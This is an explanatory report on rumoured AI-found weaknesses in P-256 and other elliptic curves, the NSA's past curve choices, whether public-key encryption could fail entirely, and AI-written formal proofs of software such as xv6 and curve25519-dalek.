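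The treatment of RSA is harder to explain that way. The 2015 list requires 3,072-bit keys, so the advisory relaxes that rule for 2,048-bit RSA but makes no exception for P-256. By the usual estimates, P-256 is stronger, with 128 bits of security against about 112. The reason could be mundane, such as a large stock of old equipment that only supports RSA. Still, the exception for RSA is better evidence for Valsorda's reading than the absence of P-256.

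Google's behaviour is also suggestive. On 3 December its Chrome security team announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. Google had no ten-year-old policy to follow, but it may have been responding to the advisory like everyone else, and it has not said that it knows the details.

In an edit to a blog post of 3 December, Bruce Schneier wrote that he had heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. He didn't know the details, but understood that other methods were safe for now. int08h mentions an anonymous source who also named Curve25519. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) relays speculation that a new algorithm cuts the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. A 256-bit curve would then have about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and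 RSA would be unaffected. Cook finds this more believable than earlier rumours but names no source for it.

These accounts agree, but they may not be independent. Valsorda's post circulated widely on 2 December, and people who read it may have repeated its conclusion as news.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," and told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. This contradicts the other accounts on RSA, unless Prince only meant that everyone should replace both. That would be sensible advice whatever the companies had found, because a quantum computer would break both. Postlethwaite called the tone of the post slightly unhelpful and noted that Prince later moderated it.

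Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, argued that people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian says Joyce sees the migration as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Joyce and Valsorda could both be right, because a serious weakness in P-256 might still take years to turn into a practical attack.

### What a broken curve would mean

Cryptographers call a scheme broken when somebody finds an attack that takes noticeably less work than the scheme's designers promised. Most other people take "broken" to mean that criminals can read their messages. If an attack reduced P-256 from 128 bits of security to 100, cryptographers would call P-256 broken and start replacing it, even though nobody could carry out the attack. SIKE was broken in both senses, because a laptop could carry out the attack on it in an hour.

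Cook estimates that an attack taking 2^85 steps would use enough energy to boil a lake and cost about $100 million, though the true cost could be anywhere between $10 million and $1 billion. The other costs in this table follow from that estimate, since each extra bit doubles the work.

| Work to break one key | Time at 10^18 operations a second | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 10^13 years | Millions of times the world's annual output |
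| 2^100 | About 40,000 years | $3 trillion |
| 2^85 (the rumour) | About 15 months | $100 million |
| 2^80 | About 14 days | $3 million |

If the attack took 2^100 operations, the practical danger would be that somebody improves it. If it took 2^80, governments and some large criminal groups could afford to run it, and the consequences would depend on what each key protects.

Browsers agree on a fresh key for each connection, so an attacker who spent $3 million would normally be able to read only one recorded session. An intelligence agency might pay that for a diplomat's messages, but a stranger's shopping data would not be worth the price. Many connections also combine X25519 with ML-KEM, and these would stay private even if X25519 failed completely. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. Older recordings are the most exposed, because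 an attacker who saved them can wait for a cheaper attack, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

The table assumes that the attacker has to start again for each key. That may be wrong, because everyone who uses P-256 uses the same curve. int08h asks whether the attack needs only a public key, many signatures from one device, or "a giant precomputed table". If someone could build a precomputed table once and reuse it, breaking each further key might take little computation, and ordinary people's traffic would be at much greater risk.

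A single software-signing key can be worth far more. A manufacturer may use the same key for years to sign every update for millions of devices. Anyone who recovered it could send those devices malicious software that they would install as a genuine update. Such a key would be worth well over $3 million to an attacker. A certificate authority's key is similarly valuable, because an attacker could use it to make a fake copy of almost any website appear genuine. Changing a signing key is easy on a web server but may be impossible on a device that has the old algorithm built into its hardware, a problem the NSA also raises in its press release.

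Cryptocurrencies are the simplest target to profit from. Bitcoin uses its own 256-bit curve, and anyone who has a wallet's private key can spend the money, with no bank to reverse the payment. Cook quotes the security researcher Justin Drake as saying that people with less than $10 million in assets don't need to do anything yet. This advice makes sense if breaking a key costs more than $10 million, but the safe amount would shrink as attacks improved. The oldest wallets are the most exposed because their public keys are visible. Newer kinds of address show only a hash of the public key until the owner spends from them.

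### The reaction in the first days

Some owners of old wallets may have taken the warning seriously. On 3 December the owners of four wallets, all untouched since bitcoin's first year, moved 50 bitcoins from each to newer types of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* the same day that bitcoin's price had also reached a two-year low. The timing alone does not show that the warning caused either event.

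*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that many experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton told the Science Media Centre that, as far as anyone understood, the weaknesses were theoretical and would take too many resources to exploit. Sassone still called this a "watershed moment" because AI keeps getting better at finding attacks.

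Some of the early alarm seems to have come from a misunderstanding. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of it to Scott Aaronson, who had written that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". People apparently took this prediction as a report of something Aaronson knew. The prediction turned out to be roughly correct.

Soghoian's main worry is that panic will cause damage. Replacing cryptography in a hurry could take important systems offline, whereas companies spent years planning and testing their repairs for the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers malfunction at the start of 2000. Official silence adds to the risk, because organisations that don't know which algorithms have the weakness can't tell which systems to fix first.

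### Where the NIST curves came from

People distrusted P-256 long before 2026. The NSA supplied it, along with several other curves, for a US standard adopted in 2000. Each curve's equation depends on a number called a seed, and the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. A hash function scrambles the seed before it enters the equation, so the agency couldn't have worked backwards from a curve it wanted to its seed. However, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a secret flaw. If one curve in a million had such a flaw, about a million attempts would be enough.

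Anthropic announced on 16 October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that the seeds for the curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. An internal Claude model worked this out in under half an hour. People had been searching for a joke phrase, because an NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from one. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

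This makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, because a long search for a flawed curve would not be expected to produce seeds that came straight out of an ordinary generator. All curves of this size could still share a weakness. Valsorda suspects that the new attack works on Curve25519 as well as P-256. If it does, tampered seeds can't be the explanation, because Bernstein chose Curve25519 by published rules, without an NSA seed.

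### Whether the NSA already knew

The NSA could have generated P-256 honestly and discovered a weakness in such curves later. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, makes the case that it did. The evidence is a series of decisions that look odd without some such knowledge:

- In 2015 the NSA removed P-256 from its approved algorithms but kept P-384. It also brought back 3,072-bit RSA, which offers only about as much security as P-256 was supposed to.
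- The same year it advised vendors who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. It gave progress in quantum computing as the reason, but a quantum computer would break RSA too.
- It later opposed combining elliptic curves with post-quantum methods, even though the combination costs little and protects users if the newer method fails. It would have seen less point in this if it knew that the curves were weak.
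- In December 2026 it still accepted P-384 as a stopgap. Wang doubts that the agency could be so confident about P-384 if it had learned of the attack only weeks before.

On this theory, the NSA gave up the secret because AI models had shown that anyone might soon find it. Wang adds that the cryptographer Alfred Menezes suspects something similar.

The agency has kept this kind of secret before. In the 1970s the NSA and IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and used that knowledge to strengthen DES, the US encryption standard of the time. They did not tell the public the reasons for the design, and academic researchers did not publish the technique until around 1990.

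Each of the decisions also has an innocent explanation. The 2015 list dropped AES-128 along with P-256, and nobody concludes from this that the NSA had secretly broken AES-128. The agency had previously approved both for information up to the "secret" level, and the new list covered everything up to "top secret", so it could have just raised its requirements. The NSA said it brought back RSA because older systems would be in use longer than it had planned. Wang finds this hard to believe, but government equipment is often kept past its planned replacement date.

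The December advisory allows a combined method that includes X25519, and Valsorda thinks this supports the agency's earlier explanation that it only wanted to keep systems simple. The agency also wouldn't have needed years of study to be confident in P-384. If the rumoured N/3 formula is right, a 384-bit curve would still have 128 bits of security, and anyone who had seen the attack could calculate that immediately.

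Keeping the weakness secret would also have carried a large risk for the US, whose banks, companies and government departments rely on 256-bit curves. Foreign intelligence agencies also employ mathematicians, who could have found the same weakness. The NSA might have accepted that risk in order to read other countries' traffic, but no public document shows that it did.

Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is slight evidence that it was not already known, but he may have meant only that it was new to the NCSC. Soghoian points out that the public knows very little about US codebreaking since the Second World War, and that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. Soghoian argues that if it did, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive migration.

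## Could public-key encryption fail altogether?

The companies that reported the December weaknesses say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, so organisations can still switch to them. In September, Pimpale raised the worse possibility that AI might show how an eavesdropper can defeat every method strangers could use to agree on a secret key. As of 5 December 2026, nobody has published anything close to such a result. It would apply only to public-key encryption, and digital signatures could survive it.

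### From broken schemes to a general break

Pimpale starts from the fact, undisputed among experts, that nobody has proved any public-key method secure, and then points to a pattern of failures. A quantum computer would break RSA, and an ordinary PC broke SIKE. In August 2026 researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, a scheme nearly 50 years old, and preliminary estimates put the computation it requires below the security level NIST had set. Pimpale suggests a common cause, which is that any mathematical structure neat enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also let an eavesdropper work it out.

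The pattern is weaker than it looks. SIKE collapsed because it published extra information that some related schemes do not. An attack that takes McEliece below a threshold is much less serious than a collapse, and longer keys might compensate for it. Pimpale also cites the attack on HAWK, but HAWK is a signature scheme, so its failure is evidence of AI's skill and only weak evidence about encryption. The lattice papers of 30 November, published after Pimpale wrote, fit the pattern better because their attack exploits extra structure. But Aaronson notes that lattice problems without that structure apparently remain unbroken.

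Pimpale has a stronger case for treating public-key methods as more fragile than symmetric ones, because only a few mathematical structures let strangers share a secret. Pimpale quotes Bruce Schneier, who described symmetric cryptography as "so much nonlinear muddle". In 1989, Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved a limited result about the need for structure. If two strangers use a scrambling function only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, they can't gain more than a modest advantage over an eavesdropper. Strong public-key encryption therefore needs some extra structure, though that doesn't mean the structure always helps the attacker.

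The last part of the argument is that AI agents could spend far more hours searching for attacks than human researchers do. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 in 2025, and Pimpale guesses that only a few hundred people work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. Developers could also train AI on weakened ciphers of increasing difficulty. The extra hours and training would make AI more likely to find the attacks that exist, but they don't affect whether every scheme has one.

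Showing that every public-key scheme fails would require a procedure that works even against schemes nobody has invented yet. Breaking the few known families one at a time seems much more likely. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Every call* that it would be "astonishing good luck" if all current protocols survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed. Pimpale argues that frequent breaks could be as bad in practice as a general one, since new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into use. This is the most convincing argument that public-key encryption could fail altogether, and it doesn't require a proof that every scheme can be broken.

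### What an answer to P versus NP would settle

A proof that P equals NP could break all public-key encryption at once if it yielded a fast algorithm. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether the two sets are the same.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. Finding a group is much harder, because even among 1,000 users there are more than 10^263 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

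Finding a private key is also an NP problem, because anyone can quickly check a guessed key against the public one. The same goes for finding an AES key from a message and its encrypted form. A fast enough algorithm for all of NP would therefore break symmetric ciphers as well as public-key methods.

But a proof that P equals NP might not supply a usable algorithm. Polynomial time includes n^100, which for a 256-bit key means 2^800 operations. The proof might also show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. In the 1970s Leonid Levin found a partial way round this by running every possible program a little at a time and checking their answers. If P equals NP, this method finds solutions in polynomial time. However, if the program that works is 1,000 bits long, the search could take about 2^1000 times as long as running that program alone. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer,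 said that almost all cryptography would become "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice" (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, but a proof of this wouldn't make encryption safe either. It would show that, for some problems, every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be rare. Cryptography needs problems that are hard for nearly every key the software generates.

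An encryption method that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published in 1978 shows the difference. It relies on the subset-sum problem: given a list of numbers and a total, find which numbers add up to it. This is among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. A small version works like this:

1. The owner picks a secret list in which each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, such as 2, 3, 7, 14. Subset sum is easy for such a list, because one can start with the largest number and work down.
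2. To disguise the list, the owner multiplies each number by 13 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 31. The public list is 26, 8, 29, 27.
3. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, someone adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends the total, 82.
4. The owner multiplies 82 by 12, which undoes the 13, and again keeps the remainder. The result is 23, or 2 + 7 + 14, so the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1.

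Subset sum may well be hard for some lists, but this method produces only easy lists in disguise. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise, which would have broken the method even if P ≠ NP had been proved.

Today's traffic is protected by factoring, discrete logarithms and the lattice problems used in cryptography. Nobody has shown that any of these problems are among the hardest in NP, and most experts doubt that they are. All of them could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP. Aaronson's summary is that P ≠ NP is necessary for this kind of cryptography but not sufficient.

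### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might be living in, given what mathematicians have been able to prove.

| World | What is true there | What security survives |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, and the algorithms are fast enough to use | Nothing that relies on a hard problem |
| Heuristica | Some problems in NP are hard, but typical cases are easy | Nothing that relies on a hard problem |
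| Pessiland | Typical cases can be hard, but nobody can create a hard case together with its answer | Nothing that relies on a hard problem |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key encryption does not | Symmetric ciphers, hash functions and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | All the main kinds of cryptography in use today |

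Impagliazzo illustrated the differences with a story about a schoolteacher who wants to stump the young mathematician Gauss. In Heuristica, the teacher would need about as long to find a hard problem as Gauss would need to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily find a problem that defeats Gauss but doesn't know the answer either. This is no use for cryptography, because the owner of a key has to know the answer. In Minicrypt, the teacher can find a problem that defeats Gauss and also knows the answer. In Cryptomania, the teacher and a favourite pupil can agree on a problem and its answer by talking in front of the class, and Gauss still can't solve it after hearing every word.

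A proof that P and NP differ would rule out Algorithmica but leave the other four worlds open, including Heuristica and Pessiland, where encryption fails even though P and NP differ.

Pimpale reports a broad consensus that the real world is Minicrypt or Cryptomania, because many different functions seem to be one-way and a single trick is unlikely to reverse them all. Claude's attack on weakened AES did exploit a neat algebraic pattern, but that pattern disappears after a few rounds of scrambling.

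Proving that we live in Minicrypt would be extremely hard. The proof would have to show that one-way functions exist, which would also settle that P does not equal NP, and that no public-key scheme can be secure. An attacker would only need a method that broke every public-key scheme in use.

### The theory in early December 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December, but two related questions had been settled in the previous six weeks. In late October OpenAI, followed by Anthropic, disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the work needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must multiply by some fixed factor with every few variables added. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as about 2^(n log log n / √log n) for n variables, leaving out constants. If the constants are 1 and the logarithms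 are to base 2, this beats trying all 2^n combinations only when n is above 65,536 (or very small). In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

The refutation matters more as evidence about hardness assumptions. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier on why people believed P ≠ NP and some similar conjectures. One reason was the long record of failed attempts, which the notes call worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". Another reason to believe P ≠ NP is that a fast method for one of the hardest problems in NP would give fast methods for all the others, which seems too good to be true. The assumptions behind public-key encryption lack this second kind of support.

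The other result made some problems look harder. On 23 November Anthropic proved that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. The statement, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, is a version of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum of all the products you can make by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted.

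*What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) shows that the table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9) has a permanent of 450 and a determinant of 0. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant in polynomial time. The new proofs show that no such shortcut exists for the permanent if the computer may only add and multiply.

According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof guarantees an amount of work that grows like 2^((log n)^(4/3)) for a table with n rows. The best known method takes about 2^n steps. For 1,024 rows, again with the constants set to 1, the guarantee is only about three million steps, in a table with a million entries. A proof that a problem is hard can therefore be of very little use for judging the sizes people use, and so can an attack.

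The result also leaves P versus NP open. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that mathematicians have proved an implication only in the other direction. Ordinary computers can manipulate individual bits, which might allow shortcuts that addition and multiplication alone do not.

Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, then raised it to 96% after the November proofs. The next evening, OpenAI released a proof that no method of multiplying large tables of numbers can beat a certain speed. Aaronson had not expected proving this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. He then wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far".

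Fortnow also believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he sees no good approach to that. A reader commented on Computational Complexity that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, must once have looked just as hopeless. It also required ruling out every alternative, and people eventually proved it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed it. Fortnow has been too cautious before, and admits that in 2022 he didn't imagine AI would be finding proofs within five years. That is a reason to lean somewhat towards Aaronson, though nobody has shown that the November techniques extend to P versus NP.

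The disagreement matters less for security than it may seem, because a proof of P ≠ NP would not change the strength of any existing key. Aaronson thinks such a proof would make it possible for the first time to prove modern cryptography secure, but doing so would take much more work. He also expects the same research to produce new algorithms, including some that break systems in use.

Basu and Sabin reported on 28 November that the speed of these discoveries had led people to suspect AI companies of hiding more. They were partly right, since OpenAI and Anthropic have now confirmed that they found cryptographic weaknesses they have not published. It is still only a rumour that somebody also has a secret proof about P versus NP, and Aaronson wrote that he could not trace the source of the rumours he had heard. The official advice to adopt ML-KEM is evidence against a practical algorithm from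 P = NP, because such an algorithm would break ML-KEM too and there would be little point in recommending it.

### Living in Minicrypt

If public-key encryption failed completely but symmetric ciphers and hash functions survived, software updates would change the least, because they rely on signatures, which can be made with only a hash function. In Leslie Lamport's method from the 1970s, the signer picks two random secrets for each bit of the message and publishes a hash of each. The signer then reveals the first secret to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and check that the result matches the published hash. A forger would have to reverse the hash function to find an unrevealed secret.

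Signing a 256-bit digest of an update this way takes 8,192 bytes, and each set of secrets can safely be used for only one signature. Later designs combine huge numbers of these sets under one short public key. NIST standardised one of these designs, SLH-DSA, in 2024. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, about three times the size of ML-DSA's. The extra size hardly matters for an update of several hundred megabytes. Manufacturers would still have to get the new public keys onto existing devices safely.

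Web browsing would be harder to protect. A bank could sign its pages to prove they were genuine, but anyone on the network could read them, along with the customer's password. To encrypt the connection, the customer and the bank would need to share a secret key in advance. A group of 1,000 people who all wanted to talk privately to each other would need 499,500 keys, one for each pair.

Pimpale's solution is a trusted intermediary that shares a different secret key with each user and each website. When someone visits their bank's website, the intermediary creates a new key for that session and sends it to both sides, encrypting each copy with the key it shares with the recipient. The browser might still show the same padlock. Many office networks have used a system of this kind, called Kerberos, for decades. The hard part is delivering a user's first key, which Pimpale thinks would probably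 have to come on something like a SIM card. SIM cards already hold a secret key shared with the phone company.

Messaging apps could have people scan a code on each other's phones when they meet, to share a secret key. Two people who never meet would have to trust the app's operator, or a mutual friend, to pass on a key without keeping a copy. Signal and WhatsApp could no longer promise those users that the company can't read their messages. Old conversations that somebody had saved in encrypted form would also be at risk.

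An intermediary that hands out everyone's keys can read everyone's traffic, impersonate anyone, and refuse to serve people. Governments would want to use those powers. Pimpale compares this with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US plan to encrypt phone calls so that police with a court order could decrypt them. The plan failed partly because people could use public-key software instead, which wouldn't be possible in Minicrypt.

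### Doing without a single trusted party

One way to limit these powers is to divide the job among several providers. Pimpale suggests five in different countries, any three of which would have to cooperate to produce a session key. The key could be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, with each provider holding one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, and therefore the key, but two points are consistent with any key. A court order to one provider would therefore reveal nothing about the key, though users would still have to trust that no three providers were working together.

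Strangers could also fall back on a method Merkle devised in the 1970s, before RSA existed. One person sends a million small puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a key and a label. The other solves one at random and announces its label. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle has that label, so they have to solve about half a million, which takes only about 2^39 steps. Raising that to about 2^80 would require sending a trillion puzzles, far too many for ordinary browsing.

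A few methods don't rely on a hard problem. Computational Complexity's *Cryptography Primer* (2026) notes that provably secure systems need some assumption, "with few exceptions". The best-known exception is the one-time pad, which combines each letter of the message with a fresh piece of a random key. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of computing can break it, even in Algorithmica, because every message of the same length is equally consistent with the encrypted text. But the key has to be as long as everything the two sides will ever send, and they have to exchange it safely beforehand and never reuse it. American codebreakers read part of the Soviet Union's traffic because it reused some of its pads in the 1940s. An embassy can send a courier with a hard drive full of random numbers, but an online shop can't do that for each customer.

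Quantum key distribution can produce such keys over a distance by sending single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, so the two sides can notice and discard the key. The method needs special equipment, and the signal fades after a few hundred kilometres of fibre unless it goes through relay stations. In today's networks, those stations can usually read the key. The two sides also have to confirm each other's identity, either with a secret they already share or with signatures. Quantum key distribution could connect a few banks or government offices, but it wouldn't replace the encryption on billions of phones.

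Pimpale wants governments and companies to standardise a system of intermediaries now and add browser support for it, so that it is ready if public-key encryption fails. A system designed calmly would probably protect privacy better than one built in an emergency. But the system would let intermediaries read traffic, and once it exists, some governments may require people to use it even if public-key encryption remains secure. Agreeing on a design and testing it on a small scale would bring most of the benefit with less of that risk.

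## Proving software correct by machine

Formal verification can prove that a program has no flaws of a precisely described kind, which no amount of searching can do. It requires long, very careful mathematics, so until recently it was too expensive for almost all software. In 2026 AI models wrote such proofs for a small operating system and for a cryptographic library that Signal uses. These proofs completely prevent some kinds of attack but have no effect on others.

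### A two-line program with hidden errors

*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, uses a tiny program to show what a proof adds to testing. The program takes two whole numbers, x and y. It divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x.

A tester might try x = 4 and y = 2, then x = 8 and y = 16. Together, these tests run every line without an error. But with x = −1 and y = 0 the program divides by zero and crashes, and x = 0 and y = −1 causes the same crash in the other branch.

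To verify the program, somebody first writes a specification, such as "for any two whole numbers, the program returns the smaller divided by the larger, without an error". The proof then covers each branch in turn. In the first branch, we know only that x is less than y, and we have to show that y isn't zero. We can't, because y could be zero, and that case is the bug.

The programmer could narrow the specification to numbers other than zero, but the proof would still fail on a real computer. A 32-bit number can range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Dividing the lowest number by −1 gives a result one higher than the maximum, which crashes the program on many processors. If the specification requires both numbers to be positive, the proof succeeds. It takes a few lines and covers every allowed pair. Testing all of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of 32-bit numbers at a billion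 a second would take more than 580 years.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step applies a fixed logical rule to something already established. In the example, one step concludes that y isn't zero. It has to cite the proved fact that numbers above zero are not zero, and show that y is above zero. If an AI cites a fact that doesn't exist, or uses one where its conditions don't hold, Lean rejects the proof.

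The verdict therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, just as anyone can check that 101 × 103 = 10,403 without knowing who found the factors. The kernel, the part of the checker that makes the decision, is also small. Klein and colleagues used the checker Isabelle/HOL, and estimate that somebody could write an independent replacement for its kernel in a few hundred lines.

A person still has to check what the theorem states and what it assumes. An author can declare an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Lean also lets authors leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry". The checker can list every axiom and gap behind a theorem, so a reader can find them without reading the proof.

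### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part of the system that controls everything else). Its team finished the main proof in 2009. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years, 11 on seL4 itself and the rest on tools that others could reuse. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) puts the handwritten part of the proof at 165,000 lines, about 19 for each line of C.

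At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving a program of ten million lines correct would take more than 12,000 person-years. Even that is probably too low, because research cited in the same post found that a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves. The post calls proof-to-code ratios meaningless for the same reason, as a team can get a low ratio by proving very little.

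The seL4 team found 160 bugs by checking the C code against a detailed design. Testing and other methods had caught only 16 of them. But maintaining the proof took a lot of work. After one change to less than 5% of the code, verifying it again took about a person-year.

Cryptographic code was the other early success. *Project Everest* (2025) looks back on an attempt to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. The project began at Microsoft Research in 2016 with about 25 people. Its main library, HACL*, has about 245,000 lines of source, including proofs, which generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. That is less than two lines of source for each line of output, partly because the team wrote programs that generate verified code in bulk. Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python all use code from the project. Nearly nine years after the project began, the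 team still had not finished verifying its program for the handshake, the step in which two computers agree on their keys.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

*o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics*, published by the consultancy Galois in early 2025, argued that formal verification was expensive because it depended on people with rare mathematical skills, so an AI with those skills could make it affordable. A later Galois post, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, reported that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps, but only with a person managing the project.

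By August 2026 the models needed much less managing. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 2024 a group led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began formalising it, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, and they expected this to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

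The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others and uses the map to suggest what to prove next. It also stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions, such as which part to do first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the proof has no gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program checked that the theorem's statement matches the one in Lean's mathematical library.

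In October the company Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages.

A large program, like a large proof, has thousands of parts that must fit together, so these projects are good evidence that AI can handle the scale. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half" of mathematics, compared with discovery. The projects are weaker evidence about software because the agents had Wiles's argument to follow and a statement that everyone already agreed on, and most software comes with neither.

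### From exercises to working programs

Most tests of AI verification have used single functions, such as one that sorts a list. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that uses 43 small software projects, based on real ones and translated into Lean. For each project, an agent has to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. For example, one specification for a banking program requires a new account to start with a balance of zero. There are 2,705 specifications across the 43 projects. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were too hard for all of the agents. The agents did worst where a property had to hold across many parts of a project, because they tried to prove each specification separately instead of building up facts they could reuse across proofs.

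*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) started from 500 real bug reports. In one, a plotting library cut off the tops of some histograms. The matching specification requires a box that contains every point and touches a point on each side. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85% of the bugs unaided and 95% when given a correct formal specification, reducing its failures from about 75 to 25. About a quarter of the fixes that passed all the usual tests were still wrong in some case. The paper's proofs cover a translation of the changed code, and they assume that the functions that code calls behave as described.

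Two other projects verified complete programs that people use. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, which verified the main modules of curve25519-dalek, the library Signal uses for elliptic-curve cryptography. It produced a complete proof in 11.4 hours for $467, without changing the code. Three people had needed five months to verify the same library, but the AI had an advantage because it started with a specification for each public function and a collection of trusted mathematical facts. The system hid the human proof from the model, though the model may have seen it in training. CryptoProver also verified a second library, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, which nobody had verified before.

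The largest example is xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe directing Claude agents that used a checker called Rocq to verify the xv6 kernel and several of the programs that run on it.

| | seL4, by hand | xv6, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
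| Proof | 165,000 lines by people | About 1.27 million lines by agents |
| Effort | 11 person-years, plus tools | Two people over 102 days, under $3,000 in AI subscriptions |
| Processor cores | One | Several at once |
| Compiler, which turns the source into machine code | Trusted | No need to trust it |
| Calls to the kernel always finish | Proved | Not proved |

The two researchers spent less than seven person-months, even assuming they worked on nothing else. The proof is about ten times longer per line of code than seL4's, but nobody has to read it. It is also quick to maintain. The researchers updated xv6 26 times during the project, and the agents typically needed 35 minutes to repair the proof after an update. They found 11 bugs, including one that could make the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program.

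The agents were good at proofs but bad at design. Several times, an agent spent days adding special cases until the researchers stopped it and gave it a better way to describe the problem. This took expert judgement, and the researchers wrote more than 6,000 prompts in all. xv6 is also tiny compared with Linux, which has tens of millions of lines, and nobody has yet reported an AI verification of a system anywhere near that size.

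### Which attacks a proof would stop

Supporters of verification hope it will end whole classes of attack. The earlier cases help test that hope, because a proof's value depends on what it proves.

| Weakness | Would a proof of memory safety stop it? | Would a proof that the program follows its standard stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A video file that makes FFmpeg write outside its memory | Yes | Yes |
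| A signature checker that accepts a pair of zeros | No | Yes |
| A password check that takes longer when more letters are right | No | No |
| The hidden symmetry in HAWK | No | No |

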